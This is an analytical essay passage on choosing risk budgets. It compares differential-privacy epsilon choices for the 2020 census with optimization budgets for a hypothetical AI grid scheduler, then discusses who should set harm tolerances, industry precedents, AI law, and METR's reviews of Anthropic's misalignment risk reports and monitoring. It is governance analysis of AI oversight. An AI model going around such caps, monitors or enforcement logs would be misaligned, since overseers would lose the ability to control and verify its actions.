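John Abowd was also chief scientist at the US Census Bureau, where he led the adoption of differential privacy for the 2020 census. The law requires the bureau to keep people anonymous, and the bureau's experiments suggested that older methods no longer protected anonymity. Using only published tables from the 2010 census, the bureau reconstructed a record for each of the 308,745,538 people counted. It linked these records to a commercial dataset and confirmed the identities of 52 million people, or 17% of the population, according to remarks by Abowd that Dwork and colleagues quote.

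The bureau released a first version of the new system in October 2019 and four more sets of demonstration data by April 2021 (Census Bureau, 2021). After early tests, many data users feared that the figures would be too inaccurate for redrawing voting districts. The bureau set accuracy targets for that purpose and raised ε to meet them. The Census Bureau's *New Disclosure Avoidance System Update Meets or Exceeds Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) gives the earlier values of ε and the April increase, and its *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics* gives the final values.

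| Release | ε for people | ε for housing | Total ε | Largest factor, e^ε | Highest estimate from a 1% start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier demonstration data | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 90 | 48% |
| April 2021 demonstration data | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | 199,000 | 99.95% |
| Final redistricting data, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 | 328 million | 99.99997% |

The bureau used a relaxed form of the definition, which allows a very small probability of exceeding these factors. The last column shows the most an attacker could learn, and a real attacker might learn far less.

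A committee chose the final values on 8 June 2021, after data users commented on the April release. Its members were all senior career executives, according to the Census Bureau's *New DAS Phase*. Most of the last increase in the privacy budget went to total population and to race by ethnicity, for areas the size of a block group (a cluster of neighbouring blocks) or larger.

The result drew opposing criticisms. Steven Ruggles, a demographer who had complained that earlier versions were inaccurate, now said the budget was too high to protect much. The Daily Herald's *Census releases guidelines for controversial privacy tool* quotes him as saying that the inventors of differential privacy regard such a high epsilon as "pointless". Alabama sued to stop the bureau from using the method on redistricting data at all. The case was later dropped, and states drew their districts from the noisy figures.

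Five years later, the Department of Commerce banned added noise in all statistical products from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), took effect on 4 June 2026 and requires the agencies to make their figures coarser instead, for example by rounding or grouping them. They may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) attributes the ban to concern that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. The order does not affect figures already published, and the bureau plans to release a demonstration product in mid-2027 for the 2030 census.

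Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) objects that the order took effect without public comment and overrode the agencies' technical expertise. In Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), Abowd predicts that coarsening will drastically reduce the detail in redistricting data and that most political mapmakers would find it unusable. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) expects less privacy, less usable data, or both.

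The ban makes the trade-off harder to see but doesn't remove it. A rounded total has no finite ε, because one person's record can change the rounded value with certainty. Rounding may still protect people well, but nobody can add up its effect across thousands of tables as they could with ε.

### How arbitrary the choices were

The census committee at least made its choice in public, after several rounds of comment. Dwork and colleagues interviewed people who had used differential privacy in practice and found no clear consensus on how to choose ε, or even on how to approach the question. Choices varied widely, and organisations shared little about them. Hsu and colleagues found that research papers also varied, using values of ε from 0.01 to 7, often with no justification. These values correspond to factors from 1.01 to about 1,100.

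Practitioners have often set privacy budgets according to how useful the results would be. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) quotes Census Bureau researchers on a project that preceded the 2020 census. A practitioner graphed accuracy against privacy loss, and the privacy-loss value (ε) that was chosen was far higher than the creators of differential privacy had envisaged. The same paper notes that plenty of theory covers an ε of up to 1, but there is much less guidance on choosing a large one. Jayaraman and Evans report in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* that machine learning engineers, too, often select a large ε to get an acceptable model without understanding its effect on privacy.

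Dwork and colleagues proposed a public Epsilon Registry, in which organisations would disclose their ε and the related design choices. Practitioners could learn from one another, and customers could compare companies, which would put pressure on the worst. The registry needs to include the design choices because ε alone doesn't show how much a company reveals. For example, a company might survey its customers to find out how many floss, using an ε so large that the noise is negligible. Publishing each person's answer with noise added would reveal who flosses, whereas publishing only the total with noise added would reveal little more than the total.

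Guidance has since improved. In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the final version of its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). NIST explains that a lack of standards had made differential privacy harder to use well. The guidelines are meant to help buyers judge software vendors' claims, such as a promise that nobody could ever be re-identified.

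Each entry in a register of optimization budgets would have to state the number of bits, the type of limit, how many schedules it covers, the base distribution, and the evidence for p0. On its own, "3.32 bits" could describe a cap or a KL limit, and it could cover one schedule or a million.

### How far the comparison holds

The mathematics of privacy budgets carries over well to optimization budgets. Both cap a worst-case ratio, so an agency can apply a privacy budget without knowing what an attacker knows, and a grid operator can apply an optimization budget without knowing which schedules are harmful. Both kinds of budget also add up over a sequence, and both express the trade between safety and usefulness as one number that people can debate.

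Proving that a system stays within a privacy or optimization budget doesn't require an estimate of the base rate. An agency can prove that its system has an ε of 1 without knowing how likely any harm was to begin with, and an engineer can prove that best-of-10 stays within 3.32 bits without knowing p0. The base rate matters when somebody has to decide whether the number is small enough. Lee and Clifton needed a starting probability to make that decision for ε.

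Unlike a grid operator, an agency can do without the base rate if it chooses a small enough ε. An attacker's estimate can rise by at most (e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1), whatever its starting point. With an ε of 0.1, the limit is 2.5 percentage points, which an agency might accept for most personal facts. A grid operator can't accept a 2.5-point increase in the chance that a schedule causes a blackout. To guarantee an increase of no more than one in 100 million whatever p0 is, the operator would have to cap the factor at about 1.00000001. That cap would rule out any useful selection, so the operator has to estimate p0.

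The agency also controls the noise and knows the exact distribution it draws from. The database doesn't change in response to what the agency publishes, but a grid does respond to its schedules. As the example of the hot power line showed, a system can stay within its cap on every schedule and still make blackouts far more common than the formula predicts.

Random noise also mostly cancels out over many results, which is why advanced composition can give a much lower total than adding up the ε values. An attacker would gain the full sum only if the noise in nearly every result favoured them. A flaw in the grid's cost score doesn't cancel out, because it can push every schedule in the same direction. The worst case is therefore more plausible for the grid than for the agency.

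Privacy losses are also usually smaller and more spread out than harms like a large blackout, which hits everyone in a region at once. A breach can be very serious for the person concerned, but Hsu and colleagues can sensibly talk about paying participants for the risk. Averages and prices that work for a survey may be a poor guide to harms like a blackout.

### Budgets that keep their form and lose their force

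The census privacy budget rose from 4.5 in the earlier demonstration data to 19.61 in the final release. The factor a budget allows grows exponentially with the budget, so slightly more than quadrupling the budget multiplied that factor by 3.6 million.

Because both budgets are logarithms, a large increase in risk can look like a modest concession. The grid operator who has 3.32 bits and needs 6.64 might ask to double the budget, which sounds negotiable but would raise the worst-case chance of a blackout from 1% to 10%. The census budget also rose in stages. A specific gain in accuracy justified each increase, while the loss of privacy was an abstract number that few people could interpret.

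Data published with a high ε may still be safe. The privacy blog *Ted is writing things* explains that differential privacy gives an upper limit on the risk, while a test attack gives a lower limit. An agency with a high ε can attack its own data, as the Census Bureau did with the 2010 tables, and gain some confidence if good attacks fail. But that confidence comes mainly from the attacks it tried, and a different attack might succeed.

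A grid operator has much less evidence besides the formal limit. The equivalent of a test attack is a search for harmful schedules, and a search that finds none doesn't set an upper limit on a one-in-a-billion harm. If the formal limit is too loose to be useful, the operator probably has nothing strong enough to replace it.

A budget stated in bits can obscure the risk, so the operator should at least list each proposed budget next to the harm it would permit. Any graph of performance against bits should also show the worst-case chance of a blackout. The final census budget of 19.61 equals 28.3 bits. If each grid schedule were capped at that number, a harm with a base rate of one in a billion could occur in about a third of schedules, or roughly one blackout every 15 minutes.

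## Who should set the budget?

The inputs to the budget formula are different kinds of claim. The harm tolerance T is a judgement about acceptable risk, and no experiment could show that 1% is right and 2% is wrong. The base harm rate p0 is a measurement. The number of decisions N is a plan, which anyone can later check against the log of schedules. The base success rate s and the number of bits the task needs are engineering findings, although someone must still decide what counts as a good schedule.

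Someone qualified to supply one of these inputs may have no standing to supply another. Engineers can estimate how often a schedule causes a blackout, but that skill doesn't entitle them to decide how many blackouts a region should tolerate. A patient who depends on a ventilator at home has a strong claim to be heard on T, though they probably have nothing to add about p0.

### When one party supplies every number

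Suppose the company that built the grid scheduler supplies all the inputs. It is 3.32 bits short, so it needs T/(N·p0) to be 100 instead of 10. People would notice if it raised T from 1% to 10%, but they might not notice if it raised T to 2.15%, counted only the 464,000 schedules due before the next review, and set p0 to one in 2.15 billion. Each change is a factor of about 2.15, and honest experts often disagree by more than that, but together the three changes multiply the ratio by ten.

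This can happen without anyone lying, because teams tend to look for faults in a test only when its estimate of p0 is unwelcome. A partial safeguard is to fix T in writing before anyone measures p0 or s. If the task then needs more bits than the limit allows, everyone can see the gap, and anyone who wants to close it has to argue openly for a higher T.

An honest operator can also set the budget too high if it doesn't pay for all the damage. If the law capped its liability for a €10 billion blackout at €1 billion, the pricing method would give it a budget of 7.17 bits instead of 3.85. Its accounts would be correct, but people who had no part in the decision would bear the other €9 billion.

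### The candidates

The developer knows the system best. It can calculate output probabilities that outsiders can't see, and it can tighten a limit within hours of finding a fault. But it can also loosen a limit that has become inconvenient. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute of this kind about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, criticised the third version of Anthropic's safety policy for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei is partly right, because a limit written before anyone understands a risk may forbid harmless things, but a tolerance can't serve as T if the developer changes it whenever it starts to restrict them.

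The grid operator knows what the task requires, keeps the incident records and is already accountable for power cuts. That makes it the obvious source for N and for the definition of a good schedule. But it also keeps the savings, which in the pricing example come to €100 million per bit over a million schedules, so it is a poor choice to set T.

A regulator doesn't profit when a schedule saves the developer money. It can add up the risk from several companies, and the law can give it authority to accept risks for people who never agreed to them individually. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, regard regulators as ultimately the most legitimate body to define acceptable risk from advanced AI. But regulators often depend on the companies for data and expertise, and a regulator that accepted the developer's p0 without checking it would leave half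 of the calculation to the developer.

The main argument for an independent assessor is that scientists outside AI companies could be harmed by a catastrophic loss of control but gain much less than employees do from going faster (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Cotra expects that standards these scientists helped write would trade speed against safety very differently. An assessor is well placed to measure p0, but has no more right than an engineer to choose T.

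The people who would lose power have the strongest claim to set T. Few of them could say whether one in 100 million is an acceptable harm rate per schedule, but that rate can be restated as a 1% chance of a large blackout over nine and a half years, or about one blackout in 950 years. A panel of ordinary citizens can discuss whether that risk is worth a cheaper electricity bill.

The following division would keep each number away from the party with most to gain from getting it wrong.

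| Input | Who supplies it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm tolerance, T | Regulator, after consulting the people at risk | Legislature and courts |
| Base harm rate, p0 | Independent assessor with full access to the base model | A second assessor |
| Number of decisions, N | Grid operator | Regulator, from the log |
| Base success rate, s, and bits needed | Developer and operator | Assessor, on fresh schedules |
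| Proof that the system stays within the cap | Developer | Assessor, from the code |

Dividing the work among several parties takes more time and money than letting the developer do everything, and would be excessive for a system that can cause only minor harm. It also doesn't help if everyone relies on the same flawed simulator.

### ARIA's plan for collective decisions

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme planned to build tools for this kind of consultation. Dalrymple's first thesis devoted one area of the programme, sociotechnical integration, to processes for diverse stakeholders to deliberate about acceptable risks and safety specifications. These processes would also produce go/no-go decisions about each new deployment, using probability bounds calculated by the programme's verification tools. Dalrymple saw a substantial risk in a method for making AI that certifiably follows any specification,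 because the people affected might have too little say in the specification.

The call for proposals offered £3.4 million, and ARIA listed acceptable risk thresholds among the open problems. ARIA had expected in the thesis to fund two to four teams, but it chose six. Two of them work on questions close to how T should be chosen. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick studies how to combine different people's safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation works on specifications produced by public deliberation. The other four projects cover AI that follows the law, the governance of organisations that do AI research, formal models of society, and ways to verify safety without revealing private information.

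The answer to Brill's question makes a large difference to a budget. Suppose three groups of electricity users would tolerate a 0.1%, a 1% and a 10% chance of a blackout. If every group has a veto, T is 0.1% and the grid's budget is zero. Setting T to the median, 1%, gives a budget of 3.32 bits, and setting it to the average, 3.7%, gives 5.21 bits. Unlike experts estimating p0, the groups have no true value to estimate, so the rule for combining their answers is a political choice. The average is easy to manipulate. If the most tolerant group claimed to accept a 100% chance of a blackout, the average would rise to about 34%, while the median would stay at 1%.

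The programme changed direction before much of this could be tried. ARIA cancelled its machine-learning area and moved the £18 million meant for it to tools for modelling and verification. In the second thesis, Ammann gives as reasons the pace of AI progress and the reduced chance of a timely international consensus on deploying AI behind formal checks.

The second thesis still includes work on processes in which diverse groups deliberate about acceptable risks, and on ways to strike a bargain between them when their preferences are only partly known. Its description of this work no longer mentions go/no-go decisions. Success now means that specifications reflect something "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". The programme may have produced good ways to ask people about T by the time it ends in late 2027, but making an operator obey the answer would require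 a law or a licence condition.

### Numerical limits in other industries

Some industries already work to an official T, and none of them derived it from pure principle.

In aviation, a failure condition that would normally destroy a large airliner has to be "extremely improbable", which official European and US guidance interprets as about one in a billion per flight hour or less. According to the European guidance, past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of these accidents caused by failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators therefore set a target of one in 10 million per flight hour for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, a number the guidance calls arbitrary, and divided the target equally among them.

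Manufacturers show compliance by combining the measured failure rates of components. The rules separately forbid any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic. Software has no measured failure rate, and Butler and Finelli calculated that nobody could run the tests needed to establish one, so the authorities require strict development procedures instead of a probability. The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours therefore doesn't apply directly to software, the part of an aircraft that most resembles an AI scheduler.

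The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set safety goals for US nuclear plants in 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island. It had published a preliminary version and evaluated it for two years. Under the final goals, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of prompt death from other accidents, or to their existing risk of dying of cancer from other causes. Americans had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit for prompt deaths was about 5 in 10 million per year.

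Nobody could observe such a small increase in deaths around one plant. The commission's staff therefore use two substitutes, whose frequencies engineers can calculate from a model of the reactor. Core damage should happen no more than about once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radioactivity no more than about once in 100,000 years. Core damage has happened often enough worldwide that people can at least tell from experience when an estimate of its frequency is far too low. The commission uses the goals to guide its rules as a whole, not as a test that each plant must pass.

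Britain set its limits after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station asked the Health and Safety Executive to publish the levels of risk it regarded as tolerable. The agency did so in 1988 and extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 as intolerable for almost any group of workers, and one above one in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It regards a risk below about one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, whoever creates the risk has to keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. For an accident that kills 50 or more people, the limit is a one in 5,000 chance of it happening each year.

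Accident statistics can show whether a whole industry meets the limit for workers, but evidence about the 50-death accident has to come mostly from models, as it would for the grid.

Applying these limits to the grid is crude, because a blackout isn't a plane crash or a reactor accident, but it shows how much the budget depends on which precedent the regulator picks. The table replaces only T, leaving N and p0 unchanged.

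| Limit applied to the grid | Chance of a blackout over a million schedules | Budget (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The grid example's own tolerance | 1% | 3.32 |
| Airliner, all system failures together | 0.83% | 3.06 |
| Britain, accident killing 50 or more | 0.19% | 0.93 |
| US reactor, core damage | 0.095% | −0.07 |
| Airliner, one catastrophic failure condition | 0.0083% | −3.58 |

The example's 1% is looser than all of these limits. If a large blackout would kill 50 people, the British limit would rule out even best-of-2. None of the precedents would allow close to the 6.64 bits that the task requires.

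Unlike a plain cap, the British approach also requires an operator below the limit to reduce the risk further if it reasonably can. With a limit of 3.32 bits, the operator would have to stop at 2 bits if the last 1.32 added little to performance.

### Who defines acceptable risk under current AI law

For the most capable general-purpose models in the European Union, the provider decides. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but it is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Under Commitment 4 in the European Commission's text, signatories agree to specify their own criteria for accepting systemic risk and use them to decide whether to proceed with a model. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of company policies (2025) quotes the same rule for decisions on whether to proceed with developing, releasing and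 using a model.

The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the company to describe and justify its acceptance criteria in a written framework. The company must also disclose whether and how input from governments and other outsiders influences its decision to proceed. The code doesn't stop the company from changing its own limit, but the company must record how and why it changed the framework.

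AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* credits the code with real progress because it requires companies to define measurable risk tiers in advance, based on what a model can do. This means a company can't wait until a model is ready for release to decide what would be unacceptable. Fixing T before measuring p0 provides the same safeguard, although the company still sets both the tiers and T. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information, gain access to models or order recalls were due to start on 2 August 2026.

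California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also lets companies set the tolerance. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which it defines by outcomes such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The law specifies the size of the harm but not its maximum probability, and T requires both. Federal law may override even this requirement. Calvin's criticisms include a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which he says would override significant parts of state law.

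Koessler and colleagues explain why companies tend to state limits as capabilities rather than probabilities. A risk threshold, such as a maximum increase in the chance of a large cyberattack, addresses what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. A capability threshold is less principled but easier to test. They recommend that a company first define the risk it accepts, then work out which capabilities would create that much risk, and mostly use those capability thresholds to make decisions. Risk thresholds could guide decisions more directly as estimates improve. The US nuclear goals are applied in a similar way, with core damage used as a substitute for deaths.

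An optimization budget is another substitute of this kind. An assessor can check it from the code, but relating it to the blackouts the regulator cares about requires p0.

Later proposals are meant to make that connection explicit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos and colleagues, 2025) starts from a stated risk tolerance and translates it into pairs of thresholds, so that once a measured sign of danger reaches a certain level, the safeguards must reach a matching level. AI Frontiers criticizes companies for comparing test results with capability thresholds without ever estimating the actual risk. These companies in effect skip the first of Koessler and colleagues' steps and keep the second. Without a stated risk, people outside a company can't tell whether its capability threshold is too high.

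### An outside check of a low-risk claim

Anthropic's risk reports argue for an overall level of risk, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of their sections. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, supports its case on misalignment with claims graded in words, such as that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The report also updates two of the company's thresholds and includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

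METR's reviewers agreed with the rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave low risk as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had also read examples, missing from the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

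This kind of agreement doesn't last long. If a system is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, that conclusion no longer applies when a more capable model arrives, and the old system's safety record provides little evidence about the new one.

Jurkovic and colleagues' review was also limited to Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions. They expect the terms of future reviews to be different.

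A second team, METR, had much more access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had written the threshold and judged its own models against it, and a well-informed outsider could reasonably dispute its answer.

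Readers can't easily settle the dispute themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion would be most useful.

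Outside review can still change what a company publishes. METR (2026) released an updated version of its earlier review, which covered the February report, alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

None of these verdicts could be used in a budget formula. "Low" might mean 1% to one reader and one in 10,000 to another, a difference of 6.64 bits. Words may be the honest choice when nobody can defend a number, but nobody can calculate a ceiling without one, so an operator who needs a ceiling has to get p0 from another source.

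### One tolerance shared among many developers

Under the EU code, each provider assesses the risks from its own models. But people are exposed to all the models, so a tolerance that looks strict for one company may be lax for the whole industry. The code's safety chapter was written on the assumption that about 5 to 15 providers would fall under its rules. If 15 companies each accepted an independent 1% chance of the same kind of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 14%.

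To keep the total at 1%, the companies would have to share that 1%. Splitting it equally among K companies would reduce each company's budget by log2(K) bits. If the grid operator were one of five companies, its budget would fall from 3.32 bits to 1. With ten companies it would be zero, and with 15 it would be −0.58. Aviation regulators similarly divided one target among 100 failure conditions, but those were all within a single aircraft, whereas companies could lobby for larger shares.

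Dividing the harm allowance equally among companies would waste some of it on those that hardly use it. Dividing it in proportion to N would give companies with the same p0 the same number of bits, but would reward companies for inflating their plans. In theory, the best split is in proportion to what each company gains per bit, but this would give companies a reason to exaggerate their gains. An auction would discourage exaggeration by making companies pay for their shares, much as governments auction permits to emit carbon dioxide. Inspectors can measure carbon dioxide at the chimney, but a company's use of the harm allowance depends on an estimate of p0. A company that underestimated p0 would need to buy less of the allowance for the same number of bits, so an auction would work only if independent assessors measured p0 first.

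Shared flaws are a further problem. Suppose ten grids use the same base model and the same specification, which omits a voltage rule. The chance of at least one blackout is still no more than the sum of their separate risks. But one unusual weather system could black out all ten grids on the same day, when no neighbour has power to spare. A regulator who sees all ten can set a separate, lower tolerance for simultaneous blackouts, which no single operator has any reason to do.

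Someone also has to reserve part of the allowance for companies that don't exist yet. If the first few companies use all of it, the regulator must either shut out newcomers or raise T, and the newcomers will ask for a higher T.

### What to disclose

Sharing a tolerance requires companies to reveal their budgets, at least to the regulator. Besides the technical details, each entry in a register of budgets should name who chose T, who measured p0, and who paid them.

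Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but writes in a personal capacity, thinks evidence is the more urgent need. In her view, companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify, so an auditor has little to check. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers can judge it for themselves instead of trusting the evaluator. Publication would also let competitors copy safety methods that work, and would expose evaluators who are too friendly to the companies they assess. She notes that a private exchange could also let companies share safety methods, but that people have tried this and found it very difficult.

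Full publication would be dangerous for the grid, because the best evidence about p0 includes schedules that pass the check and would cause a blackout, and saboteurs could use a list of them. The operator could instead publish T, N, the number of bits, the estimate of p0 and the size of the tests behind it, and show the harmful schedules only to the regulator and the assessors. Cryptography may eventually reduce how much has to stay secret. Ammann wants proofs that a regulator can check without seeing the sensitive details, and that demonstrably refer to the system in use.

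Disclosure also has to cover whether the limit was switched on. The Next Web reports that Anthropic first deployed models with filters to block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but that until April 2026 the filters were off for 133 million chats with contractors. The public learned of this because Anthropic put it in its own risk report. A scheduler's budget could be well chosen and still go unenforced for months if one route to the grid bypassed the code that enforces the cap. The operator's log should therefore record how many candidates the system drew for every schedule and which of them it used, and the regulator should be able to read that log without asking the developer.
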